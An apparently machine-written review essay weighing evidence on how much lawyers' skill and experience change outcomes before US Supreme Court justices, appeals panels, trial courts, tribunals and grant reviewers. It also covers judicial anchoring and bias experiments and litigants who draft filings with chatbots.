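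The result for votes is more robust than the result for wins. Experience helped to win votes in both the full and the matched data, even when Nelson and Epstein raised the threshold for counting as experienced from one earlier argument to as many as ten. But when they applied their statistical controls to all 1,080 cases without matching, experience made no significant difference to who won. The 14-point advantage appeared only after matching, which discards cases that have no good counterpart. Some of the earlier studies they summarise found a small effect of experience, while Johnson and colleagues found that experienced lawyers got better grades from Blackmun but did not win more votes.

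Matching can't rule out that experienced lawyers had stronger cases, since Nelson and Epstein had no measure of the merits. But they did test one way strong cases might reach experienced lawyers. Clients might switch to a veteran for the argument once the Court agreed to hear their case. In 214 cases since 2000 in which the government's opponent had asked the Court to hear the case, the lawyer changed 21% of the time. Newcomers argued slightly more than half of these cases, and clients who kept their original lawyer were no more or less likely to win.

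This is somewhat reassuring, but 21% of 214 is only about 45 cases, and an experienced lawyer can choose a promising case long before the Court agrees to hear it. If the cases in Nelson and Epstein's data varied as much as those in Corley and Feldman's, cases only about a third of a standard deviation stronger would give veterans the whole 11-point advantage. The best reason to believe that experience causes at least part of the advantage is that it still helped in studies where courts assigned public defenders at random.

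If experience does help, it isn't clear why. *Courtroom capital* (Boulaziz, Hermansen and Pavone) argues that the advantage comes mainly from familiarity with particular judges, not from knowing the court's procedures. A lawyer who knows the judges might choose arguments that appeal to them, or the judges might trust a lawyer they have seen before. Nelson and Epstein found almost no advantage from connections. After matching, former Supreme Court clerks and lawyers at Washington firms did no better than others. But a former clerk may have served decades ago, under different justices. A lawyer who has argued several recent cases has learned about both the procedures and the judges, so a count of past arguments can't separate the two explanations.

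### The federal courts of appeals

The US courts of appeals sit one level below the Supreme Court and usually decide cases in panels of three judges. Haire, Hartley and Lindquist studied 285 of these courts' decisions from 1982 to 1993 in *Attorney Expertise, Litigant Success, and Judicial Decisionmaking*, all on claims that a product had injured someone. For each side, they counted how often its most experienced lawyer had appeared before the same court. The companies generally had more experienced lawyers. Their lawyers were new to the court in 20% of cases, compared with 35% for the plaintiffs' lawyers.

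Having a more experienced lawyer than the other side made no difference. Plaintiffs who appealed won 39.1% of the time when their lawyer was the more experienced one and 37.1% when the opponent's was. Companies that appealed did slightly worse with the more experienced lawyer. What did matter was having a complete newcomer:

| Who was represented | All lawyers | Lawyer new to the court |
| --- | --- | --- |
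| Plaintiff appealing | 37.1% won | 24.0% won |
| Company appealing | 36.7% won | 30.0% won |
| Plaintiff defending an earlier win | 65.6% won | 60.0% won |
| Company defending an earlier win | 64.1% won | 63.8% won |

Haire and colleagues then modelled 841 votes by individual judges, accounting for the judge's ideology, the lower court's decision and some facts of the case. When the plaintiff's lawyer was new to the court, the log-odds of a vote for the plaintiff were 0.85 lower, enough to turn a 50% chance into 30%. A newcomer on the company's side had no clear effect. Haire and colleagues suggest that lawyers below some threshold of experience harm their clients, and that further experience beyond it adds little.

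They also suggest a different explanation, that newcomers argue well enough but appeal cases they should have dropped. Among plaintiffs' appeals, 22.5% of those brought by newcomers involved a dispute over whether the claim came too late, compared with 15.9% of those brought by experienced lawyers. The table is consistent with this explanation, since newcomers did much worse when they chose to appeal but only a little worse when they were defending a win on appeal. If they were simply poor advocates, one would expect them to lose more often in both positions. The groups are small, so this is suggestive at best, but it is a reason to doubt that the whole 0.85 reflects how judges respond to argument.

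A later study, Szmer and Songer's *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, found a clearer benefit from good lawyers. It combined statistics with interviews of more than 60 appeals judges, and found that frequent litigants hire better lawyers, who contribute to their success even after accounting for ideology. Frequent litigants can also settle their weak cases and appeal only the promising ones, so selection may still explain part of their better record. Overall, research on these courts gives stronger evidence that bad representation hurts a party than that brilliant representation helps one.

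### Ideology against advocacy

Most research on the Supreme Court explains the justices' votes by their political preferences and leaves out lawyers. Nelson and Epstein checked five political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found no article that considered whether lawyers outside government affect the result.

Corley and Feldman's estimates allow a direct comparison. Each row below changes one factor by one standard deviation in the appellant's favour and keeps the others at their averages:

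| What changes | Push in log-odds | Chance of a justice's vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 62% |
| The justice is ideologically closer to the appellant's side | 1.39 | 87% |
| The appellant's oral argument gets a better grade | 0.55 | 74% |
| The appellant's brief cites more precedents | 0.30 | 69% |
| The appellant's brief gets a better writing score | −0.20 (may be chance) | 57% |

Justices' ideology has about two and a half times the effect of oral argument on their votes. This comparison probably overstates the role of ideology, because researchers estimate it from the justices' past votes, which should be good at predicting their votes. But the evidence that ideology matters is much stronger than the evidence for oral argument. All nine justices hear the same two lawyers argue the same case, so neither the merits nor the quality of the advocacy can explain why they disagree.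 Researchers have no comparison this good for the lawyers, since the Court rarely hears a case argued again by different people.

A good argument can persuade even justices who are inclined to vote the other way. Johnson and colleagues estimated that a better oral argument raised the chance of a vote from an ideologically opposed justice from 32.2% to 47.6%, an increase of about 0.65 in log-odds. The justice would still be slightly more likely to vote against the appellant, but five votes are enough to win at the Supreme Court, so persuading one opposed justice can decide a case.

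Lax finds this kind of influence puzzling. If two justices want opposite things from the law, the same information can't show both that a ruling for the appellant would serve their aims. He suggests that a good lawyer might instead make the position clearer and its consequences less uncertain. Justices who dislike uncertainty would then find it more attractive, whatever their politics.

Ideology seems to matter less in the courts of appeals, where precedent binds judges more tightly. Haire and colleagues grouped judges by the president who appointed them. The most liberal and most conservative groups differed by 0.45 in log-odds, about half the disadvantage of a plaintiff whose lawyer was new to the court. The legal basis of the claim made a larger difference. Plaintiffs gained 0.76 when they sued under strict liability, a rule that can hold a company responsible for a defective product even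 if it was not careless. The appointing president is only a rough guide to a judge's views, so these figures probably understate the role of ideology.

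## Trial courts and tribunals with assigned lawyers

Defendants who can't afford a lawyer usually have to take the one the court assigns. Where courts assign lawyers by rota, lawyers and clients don't choose each other, so studies of these courts avoid the main doubt about the appeal-court studies. But trial lawyers do much more than argue, which makes it harder to tell how much of their effect comes from persuading judges.

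### Public defenders and appointed lawyers

Starting in April 1993, a court clerk in Philadelphia logged every murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer and assigned one in five to salaried public defenders. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. Anderson and Heaton followed 3,157 of these defendants, whose cases began between 1994 and 2005.

Many defendants didn't keep the type of lawyer they drew. Only 59% of those sent to the public defenders still had one at the formal arraignment, because some hired their own lawyer and the defenders had a conflict of interest in other cases. Of the other group, 15.5% had moved to a public defender. Comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with would reintroduce selection bias, so Anderson and Heaton compared the groups as the clerk first assigned them, then scaled up the difference to account for the switching. For example, 26.2%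 of one group and 19.5% of the other received life sentences, a gap of 6.7 points. Since the clerk's draw changed the type of lawyer for only about 44% of defendants, the effect on those defendants was about 6.7 / 0.44 = 15 points.

Their preferred estimates also adjust for criminal record, charges and other details:

| Outcome | Defendants first assigned an appointed lawyer | Effect of having a public defender |
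| --- | --- | --- |
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | −4 points (may be chance) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | −11 points (a 19% cut) |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | −16 points (a 62% cut) |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | −2.6 years (a 24% cut) |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | +21 points |

The changes in murder convictions and life sentences correspond to about −0.44 and −1.15 in log-odds. The conviction figure is less reliable, because without the adjustments it shrinks to 5 points, which could easily be chance. The effect on life sentences is 15 points without the adjustments and 21 points when Anderson and Heaton compare only co-defendants in the same case.

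They also tried the method used in most earlier studies, which compares defendants by the lawyer they actually had and adjusts for recorded differences. With that method, the estimated effect on life sentences fell to about 5 points and the effect on murder convictions disappeared. Selection had therefore hidden most of the lawyers' effect in Philadelphia. The appeal-court studies could also understate the effect of lawyers, though the usual worry is that they exaggerate it.

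Radha Iyengar's 2007 study of federal courts also used random assignment. As Anderson and Heaton summarise it, public defenders' clients got sentences 16% shorter than those of appointed private lawyers' clients, compared with 31% in Philadelphia. Anderson and Heaton suggest that the difference may arise because lawyers matter more in murder cases, or because federal courts paid appointed lawyers by the hour while Philadelphia paid them a flat fee for preparation.

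Both studies compare two ways of organising a defence. The Philadelphia defenders worked in pairs, with their own investigators and a budget for expert witnesses, while appointed lawyers had to ask a judge for the money. To estimate how much individual lawyers differ, a study must compare lawyers who work under the same arrangements.

### Differences between individual lawyers

Abrams and Yoon made this comparison for 76 public defenders in one Las Vegas office, using 11,866 felony cases. On average, 39% of clients went to jail or prison. The rate was 14 percentage points lower for a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability than for one at the 10th. The article gives two figures for the difference in average sentence length between these two lawyers, 1.2 months and 5.8 months. The 1.2 figure may be an error, because it is also the article's estimate for ten years of experience.

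*Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind. It analysed 20,895 misdemeanour charges from 2013 to 2022 in Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin. The county assigned the cases to 180 private lawyers by working through an alphabetical list. The charges carried a possible jail term, but 53% were dismissed, the best result for a defendant.

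Mikdash and colleagues estimated each lawyer's *value-added* with a method that economists use to rate teachers. To rate a lawyer in a given month, they took the lawyer's dismissal rate in all other months and adjusted it for the type of charge, the defendant, the court and the date. They left out the current month so that a lucky result couldn't count as evidence of the skill used to explain it. They then pulled each rating towards the average, most strongly for lawyers with few charges, whose records depend most on luck.

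A lawyer one standard deviation better at winning dismissals raised the chance of dismissal by 2.4 percentage points. Moving from a lawyer at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th raised it by 6 points, or about 0.24 in log-odds. A lawyer one standard deviation better also reduced the chance of jail, but only by 0.8 points from an average of 33%.

The 14-point gap in Las Vegas and the 6-point gap in Texas are probably closer than they look. Each Las Vegas lawyer had about 156 cases, few enough for equally good lawyers to end up with different records by chance. A rough correction based on Abrams and Yoon's statistical test reduces the 14 points to about 11. The Texas method pulls every rating towards the average, which makes lawyers look more alike than they are. The studies also measured different outcomes. When Mikdash and colleagues rated lawyers by how well they kept clients out of jail,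 one standard deviation was 2.5 points, which implies a gap of roughly 6 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

One standard deviation of lawyer quality in Texas corresponds to about 0.10 in log-odds, far less than the 0.55 for a better oral argument at the US Supreme Court. Some difference is expected because an oral argument grade measures one lawyer's performance on one day, while value-added measures a lawyer's average effect over many routine cases. Still, only the Texas figure comes from near-random assignment.

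### Does experience help?

In Las Vegas, ten more years of experience in the office shortened the average sentence by 17% and lowered the chance of jail or prison by 1.7 percentage points. In Texas, however, the better lawyers were slightly less experienced and less likely to have attended a top-20 law school.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the Texas relationship is tiny. Twenty extra years of experience went with a drop in value-added equivalent to about a tenth of a percentage point in dismissals. Experience, law school and race together explained only 8% of the differences between lawyers. Experience was also a weak guide in Las Vegas, where ten years of it accounted for less than 2 points and lawyers differed by 11 to 14. Abrams and Yoon also found no reliable benefit from a better law school.

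The studies also measured experience differently. Abrams and Yoon counted years in one public defenders' office, where a newcomer has to learn how the local prosecutors and judges behave. Mikdash and colleagues counted years since law school, which averaged 21. If lawyers learn most in their first few years, most lawyers in the Texas data had little left to learn.

Who stays in the job may matter as well. A private lawyer who becomes good at criminal defence can leave the court's list for clients who pay more, so the veterans who remain may be those with fewer offers. Similarly, lawyers and judges in Philadelphia told Anderson and Heaton that low fees kept many respected lawyers off the list there. A salaried office also loses good lawyers, but it can offer them promotion and steady pay. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither study observed the lawyers who left.

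### How much of this is argument before a judge?

The head of the Las Vegas office told Abrams and Yoon that far fewer than 5% of felony cases reached trial. Among clients who pleaded guilty, 74% pleaded to the original charge and the rest to a lesser one. Having a lawyer with ten more years of experience lowered the share who pleaded to the original charge by nearly 4 percentage points. Lawyers get lesser charges from the prosecutor, but a judge still sets the sentence after a guilty plea, and lawyers can argue about it, so the low trial rate doesn't rule out persuasion in court.

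In Texas, about 7% of charges went to trial, and more than 90% of dismissals came before trial. Most of what made a lawyer good at winning dismissals must therefore have happened before trial too, and Mikdash and colleagues think dealings with prosecutors were important.

Their more detailed tests cover only why Black defendants gained more than White defendants from having a lawyer in the top 10%. The extra gain was 6 to 9 percentage points in the chance of dismissal, and nearly all of it came before trial. The top lawyers did not seem to file more motions or go to trial more often for Black clients in particular, though these estimates are imprecise. The extra gain reached 15 points for charges that are harder to prove because they depend on intent or judgement, such as disorderly conduct. It was much smaller, and could be due to chance, for charges that usually come with clear evidence,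 such as drug possession.

This fits the idea that advocates matter most when the answer is uncertain, but the support is indirect because the comparison shows only where Black defendants gained more than White ones. It would miss any benefit top lawyers gave both groups equally on drug charges. Another result doesn't fit well with the idea of a single skill of persuasion. A lawyer who raised dismissals by 10 points for Black clients raised them by only 0.6 points for White clients. Splitting each lawyer's cases by race makes both ratings less reliable, which weakens the link between them, but probably not enough to explain so large a gap.

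The best evidence of what the lawyers did comes from Philadelphia. Anderson and Heaton interviewed 20 judges, public defenders and appointed lawyers, who mostly blamed poor preparation for the appointed lawyers' results. An appointed lawyer received $2,000 for preparing a murder case for trial, however long it took, and then up to $400 for each day in court. Lawyers in comparable federal cases worked a median of 436 hours, which at the Philadelphia fee comes to less than $5 an hour. Appointed lawyers could take as many cases as they liked, and some interviewees said that judges preferred lawyers who kept cases moving.

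The public defenders spent much more time with their clients than appointed lawyers did, partly to win enough trust to persuade them to accept a plea bargain. Some appointed lawyers disapproved of this. One thought time with the client "was highly overrated" and generally accepted a client's wish to go to trial.

So the person the public defenders most needed to persuade was often their own client. Assuming that nobody who pleaded guilty got a life sentence, about 36% of the appointed lawyers' other clients did. If the extra 21 percentage points of guilty pleas came from typical clients among those who would not otherwise have pleaded guilty, they would have prevented about 8 points of life sentences, half of the 16-point reduction. If the defenders concentrated on the clients in most danger of a life sentence, plea bargains could explain nearly all of the reduction.

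Better work in court could explain the remainder. In 89 cases where a public defender represented one defendant and an appointed lawyer represented the other, the public defenders' clients won 25 complete acquittals and the appointed lawyers' clients won 16. Both defendants faced the same police investigation, though one may have been more involved in the crime. Anderson and Heaton can't tell whether the defenders argued better at trial or chose better cases to try, because lawyers and clients decide together whether to go to trial, so the cases tried aren't a random sample. Only about a quarter of defendants gave up their right to a jury, so the decision-maker wasn't always a judge.

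These studies therefore give strong evidence that lawyers change outcomes, but only weak evidence that judges are easy to sway. Prosecutors are legal experts too, and one who drops a doubtful charge after hearing from a good lawyer is responding to argument. But prosecutors also have a stake in the result, and may drop a charge because a well-prepared opponent would make the trial long and risky, even if they still think the defendant is guilty.

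### Hearings before a single official

Disputes over welfare benefits and asylum are a closer test of how advocacy affects experts, because an official who handles such cases every day decides them alone, without a jury, and the parties usually have much less room to bargain.

Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evidence in Legal Assistance*, randomly selected who would be offered free representation by Harvard law students among about 200 people fighting for unemployment benefits in Massachusetts. About three-quarters of claimants won with or without the offer. Those with the offer won slightly more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The offer also delayed the decision by about two weeks.

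One explanation is that the judges in these hearings question claimants directly. A judge who knows which facts matter can ask for them, so a claimant who can't construct an argument may lose little. If that is right, a judge who asks questions can provide much of the help an advocate would. But the trial was small enough to have missed a benefit of 10 percentage points. Some claimants without the offer also found help elsewhere, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

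A later trial by the same researchers and Jonathan Hennessy, published in 2013, had a very different result. It concerned tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts district court, all of whom received limited legal help. About two-thirds of those offered a lawyer of their own kept their homes, compared with one-third of the others, a difference of about 1.4 in log-odds. The legal aid office had looked for tenants it thought a lawyer could help, so the effect on an average tenant may be smaller. The landlord may also have a lawyer. Many eviction cases end in a settlement, so some of the benefit probably came from bargaining, as in the criminal courts.

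Asylum seekers and disability claimants win far more often when they have a representative, but the best-known figures don't come from random assignment. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that US immigration judges granted asylum to 46% of applicants with a lawyer and 16% of those without. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2017 that disability claimants with a representative won benefits nearly three times as often as those without.

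Part of these gaps must come from selection, because disability representatives normally earn a fee only if the claimant wins and so have good reason to turn down weak claims. Lawyers also gather evidence before the hearing, such as medical records or information about conditions in an applicant's home country. The official then has a fuller file and would be right to decide differently. Of these studies, only the unemployment trial both randomises the offer of representation and leaves little room for bargaining. It found no clear effect, but one trial is too little evidence to conclude that such officials resist good advocacy.

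### Litigants who use AI instead of a lawyer

A person without a lawyer can now get a fluent legal document from a chatbot in minutes. This changes the written argument without providing much of the other work a lawyer does, so it could help researchers separate the effect of the writing from the effect of that other work.

Most of the early evidence concerns the number of filings. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million US federal civil cases. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 16.9% afterwards, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI but doesn't prove that AI caused the increase.

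State courts show a similar trend. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) describes research on four of them. In Santa Clara County, the share of examined complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. Such estimates depend heavily on the method. With different settings, one detector labelled anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints as AI-written.

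Cohen-Sasson also has data on outcomes. The study scored complaints by plaintiffs without lawyers on three features common in AI writing: even sentence lengths, certain favourite words and a varied vocabulary. It then compared high-scoring complaints with the rest, leaving out those written on standard court forms:

| Complaints filed after ChatGPT's release | AI-like | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
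| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The AI-like complaints had more citations but did worse. The difference in wins means little because the numbers are small: about 3 wins in 47 judgments for the AI-like complaints and 28 in 333 for the others. The difference in dismissals is unlikely to be chance, but AI may not have caused it. If a chatbot makes it easier to sue, more people with weak cases will do so, and nearly 80% of the AI-like complaints came from people who had not appeared in the data before, compared with 70% of the others.

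Timing could also produce part of the gap. AI-like complaints became more common every year, so they are newer on average. The outcome figures cover only cases that have ended, and the new cases that have ended are mostly those that courts dismissed quickly. The scoring is also imperfect, since some people wrote like this before chatbots existed.

Even so, the results give no evidence that judges reward a complaint for looking professional. A judge can check whether a citation exists and whether it supports the claim. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that courts have received AI-assisted filings with invented cases and confident misstatements of the law. It also argues that people without lawyers lack procedural knowledge, which is separate from legal reasoning. Someone who sues in the wrong court or misses a deadline will lose even if the complaint is well written. To find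 out whether better arguments alone would help, researchers would need to offer an AI tool to some litigants at random, as Greiner and Pattanayak did with offers of help from law students.

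## Experiments on whether training protects judges

Unlike a court, an experimenter can give many judges the same case and randomly vary one detail. If the detail is legally irrelevant, judges who see it should rule the same way, on average, as judges who don't. Most of these experiments take place at judges' conferences, where each judge reads a short invented case and writes down a ruling. The rulings have no consequences, so the judges may take less care than they would in court.

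### Irrelevant numbers

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 US federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgement and found all five. One was *anchoring*, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. The judges had to set damages for a teacher who lost an arm after a truck hit him. Half of them first ruled on a request to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Nearly all rejected the request, which had no merit, but they then awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 from judges who never saw the request.

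The same researchers went on to find anchoring in other groups of judges, as they describe in *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007) and *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015). In the last three rows below, each judge sentenced two unrelated offenders, one for a minor assault and one for manslaughter:

| Judges | What should not have mattered | Decision without it | Decision with it |
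| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 trial judges | A $10 million settlement demand | $700,000 (median) | $1 million (median) |
| Administrative law judges | A $415,300 award on a television show | $6,250 (median) | $50,000 (median) |
| 71 US military judges | Sentencing the manslaughter first | 1.15 years for the assault | 1.61 years |
| 39 Arizona judges | Sentencing the manslaughter first | 0.56 years | 0.82 years |
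| 62 Dutch judges | Sentencing the manslaughter first | 0.14 years | 0.76 years |

Some of these numbers might have been informative, since a plaintiff who demands $10 million may know how serious the injury is. Rachlinski and colleagues accept that this weakens much of the evidence. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) avoided this problem in a German experiment, *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences*, by having legal professionals throw dice before choosing a sentence. The sentences moved towards the number thrown, and experienced participants were no less affected than others.

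The dice result now looks less secure than anchoring in general. Rachlinski and colleagues doubt that judges took such an odd task seriously. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which pools research from many fields, found a large effect overall but a smaller one, or none, when the number was random. Bystranowski, Janik and Próchnicki pooled the legal experiments in 2021 and found an average effect of 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group, according to Palo Alto University's summary, *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*. With an effect that size, the typical person who saw an anchor would be closer to it than about 72% of those who didn't. The researchers also found signs that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones.

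Judges may understand a case well and still struggle to turn their view of it into a number. Rachlinski and colleagues favour a theory by the psychologists Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon, who asked people to estimate the weight of a giraffe. People who had just estimated a raccoon's weight gave lower figures, but their estimates of the giraffe's height and of how many grand pianos would balance it did not change. If anchors similarly affect the numbers judges choose but not their view of the case, they should change the size of an award much more than the decision about who wins.

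Advocates can exploit anchoring because they choose what to ask for. In an earlier experiment by Englich and Mussweiler, sentences moved towards the figures that prosecutors and defence lawyers suggested. In real cases in Maryland, officials sometimes filled in sentencing forms wrongly, and the mistaken recommendations also influenced the sentences judges imposed.

*Framing*, another of the five errors, means responding differently to the same choice depending on whether someone describes it as a loss or a gain. The magistrate judges were somewhat less prone to it than lay people, but not immune. *Gains, Losses, and Judges* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2018) found framing effects again in eight studies with more than a thousand judges.

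### Evidence that judges had to disregard

Judges often have to exclude evidence and then decide the case as if they had never seen it. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, found that judges usually struggled to do this. Their decisions shifted when they knew about a settlement demand, a confidential conversation between lawyer and client, an alleged rape victim's sexual history or a plaintiff's criminal record. This happened even when the judges themselves had ruled the information inadmissible.

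The judges did much better at disregarding a statement that the police had obtained by violating a suspect's right to a lawyer. According to *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), a blog post about the study, 20.7% of the judges who knew about the excluded statement convicted the defendant, compared with 17.7% of those who didn't. That difference could easily be due to chance.

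Judges who use forbidden information may be unable to put it out of their minds, or they may not want to. Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Intentionally Biased*, argue that people often use such information on purpose. A judge might think it wrong to award millions to someone who would have settled for $175,000, whatever the rules of evidence require. Training in how to disregard information would not help much if judges are using it on purpose. Judges might have excluded the unlawful statement because they agreed with the reason for excluding it, but the experiment didn't test this.

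### Sympathy and precedent

The same group has also studied judges' feelings about the people before them. Wistrich, writing in the US magazine Reason, concludes that sympathy and other emotions influence judges' decisions, but the group's experiment with bankruptcy judges found no influence from some of the emotional factors it tested.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, ran a more realistic test in which 32 US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal, with briefs. The study randomly varied a weak precedent (an earlier ruling that the judges could consider but that did not settle the case) and legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants.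 Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

A gap of 45 percentage points is at least 1.9 in log-odds, more than three times the estimated effect of a better oral argument at the US Supreme Court. But with about 16 judges per defendant, the gap is a difference of roughly seven decisions, and the margin of error is around 30 points either way. Small studies that find an effect also tend to overstate it.

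The later studies support the finding about precedent better than the one about sympathy. Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave a similar task to 299 judges in seven countries and again found no effect of precedent, even in countries whose legal systems rely on it. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, preregistered their analysis and had 61 US federal judges spend 50 minutes on a car accident case. They found no effect of sympathy and, at best, weak evidence that the law made a difference. It seems likely that irrelevant facts about a party sometimes sway judges, but usually by much less than 45 points.

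### Political loading

In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues found that judges can resist a bias that affects the public. They gave problems in interpreting statutes to 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public, and measured their cultural values. One problem asked whether an officer had broken the law by alerting a family-counselling centre. The centre opposed abortion in one version and was pro-choice in the other, which made no legal difference. Among members of the public with egalitarian and individualist values, 52% found a violation in the pro-choice version and 60% in the anti-abortion version.

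The public's answers followed their values, but the judges' and lawyers' answers did not. The law students were only slightly less biased than the public. The judges also had strong values, as shown by their dividing along the same lines as the public on contested political issues. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience protect people from political bias, but only when they are reasoning about law.

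This is good evidence because the study had far more judges than Spamann and Klöhn's, and its results for other groups showed that the same problems could reveal bias. Bias also fell from students to practising lawyers, which fits the idea that experience helps, though people who stay in the profession may differ from those who leave it. The abortion problem is a weak test on its own. If the judges split evenly by version and by values, each group had about 63 people, too few to detect a shift of 8 points reliably. The public divided more sharply on the study's other statutory problem, so the judges had more bias to resist there.

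The result is compatible with the strong link between ideology and votes at the Supreme Court. Kahan and colleagues tested whether judges read the same law differently depending on whom it helps, so a justice who always reads a statute narrowly for political reasons would pass. The Court also chooses disputed cases, which the usual methods of interpretation are less likely to settle.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) compares 31 US federal judges with 91 students at elite law schools in the same experiment. The students followed the law and ignored sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. This result is harder to explain, because the judges were the less biased group in Kahan and colleagues' study. Perhaps experience teaches judges to set politics aside but also to care about the person in front of them. The number of judges and the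 design closely match Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, so the comparison may depend on the same few judges and should not count as a second confirmation.

### Does training protect only on familiar tasks?

Outside their own field, judges reason much like other educated people. Guthrie and colleagues gave 252 Florida judges three short puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. In one, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. 28% of the judges correctly answered that the ball costs 5 cents, while 69% answered 10 cents. The judges averaged 1.23 correct answers out of 3, between the averages for students at Michigan and Harvard, and judges with more years on the bench did not score higher.

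Judges sometimes reason better about familiar legal questions. In one of the group's experiments, judges read about a police officer who smelled what might be drugs in a parked car. Some had to decide whether to issue a search warrant, and 23.9% of them said yes. Others learned that the officer had already searched the car and found drugs and a murder weapon, and 27.7% of them ruled the search lawful. Knowing what the search had found therefore made no clear difference. But knowing the outcome had a large effect when judges had to say how an appeal had most likely ended. Among those who had read that the appeal court upheld the original order, 81.5% called this the most likely result, compared with 28% to 40% of those who had read of a different outcome.

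Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the detailed rules on searches prompted the judges to think carefully. They also note that the judges had to make a prediction for the appeal question but a ruling for the search question, and judges make rulings every day.

Familiarity can't fully explain these results, because trial judges routinely have to set damages, sentence offenders and disregard excluded evidence, and they did badly at all three. Guthrie and colleagues think that practice improves intuition only when people find out quickly whether they were right. Judges rarely learn whether a sentence was too long, and appeals are slow and uncommon. Poor feedback fits the results on damages and sentencing, but judges resisted bias when interpreting statutes, where they also get little feedback. Training seems to protect judges on some legal tasks, but no existing theory reliably predicts which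 ones.

### Rules, written reasons and time

Klerman and Spamann directly tested whether a precise rule constrains judges more than a flexible standard and found at best weak evidence that it does, even though the search experiment makes detailed rules look promising. A rule that limits the possible answers is more dependable. Sentencing guidelines, for example, can keep an anchor from adding ten years to a sentence, though the anchor can still influence the judge.

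Giving judges better numbers for comparison had mixed results. Rachlinski and colleagues asked 242 Ohio judges to value the teacher's lost arm after he mentioned a television award:

| Award the teacher mentioned | Median damages | Median damages after reading about three real awards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $150,000 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| No amount | $750,000 | $1 million |
| $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |

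The comparison cases removed the high anchor's effect on the median award, but they did not reduce the low anchor's effect, and they raised awards overall. In their 2015 article, the researchers expect a rival figure from the other side to make awards more stable, but in a summary for Reason they write that competing figures don't work because people concentrate on one of them.

The administrative law judges were just as prone to anchoring when they had to explain their awards. Written reasons may also fail to reveal a bias. The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment never mentioned the facts about the defendant. They wrote about policy and legal points, including the precedent, even though the precedent had no detectable effect on their rulings.

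Guthrie and colleagues recommend giving judges more time, since people in a hurry rely more on intuition. That is sensible, but none of these experiments compared rushed judges with unhurried ones. Spamann and Klöhn found a large effect even though their judges had nearly an hour with one case.

### Irrelevant facts and skilled arguments

Almost all of these experiments varied a fact that should not matter. None compared a skilful argument with a clumsy one for the same side, so they can't measure the advocacy effect. A judge who ignores a party's politics may still prefer the better brief, and a judge who is prone to anchoring may be good at spotting a weak argument. The experiments do identify some things a skilled advocate could use, such as an ambitious opening figure or a sympathetic detail about the client.

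One experiment came closer to testing the effect of argument. Researchers asked 87 Minnesota judges to sentence a fictional offender for aggravated robbery, and gave half of them extra information about the harm prison can do. Those judges chose shorter sentences. A defence lawyer could have made the same points, and taking them into account would not have been a mistake.

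## Grant reviewers and the writing of proposals

The Dutch experiment that withheld proposal texts found no clear sign that reviewers' rankings depended on the text. This is surprising because research funders rarely have anyone argue against a proposal. Reviewers read the applicant's own case, usually with a CV, and have to find the weaknesses themselves, so one would expect good writing to sway them.

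### Withholding the proposal

Simsek and colleagues studied 182 applications in the social sciences and humanities. The Dutch Research Council sent each application to two of its 58 regular panellists, who decided which would go forward, and to two of 41 shadow panellists, whose scores had no effect on funding. Of the shadow panellists, 21 had only the CVs and short summaries. Everyone scored the applicant (40% of the overall score), the proposed research (40%) and its usefulness to society (20%).

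The table shows how often a shadow panellist and a regular panellist preferred the same application out of a pair, where guessing would give 50%:

| Score | Both read the full proposals | Only the regular panellist did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant | 59.7% | 62.0% |
| Proposed research | 53.4% | 50.1% |
| Usefulness | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Overall | 58.9% | 55.2% |

The overall gap of 3.7 percentage points has a p-value of 0.43, meaning that if the text made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 43% of the time.

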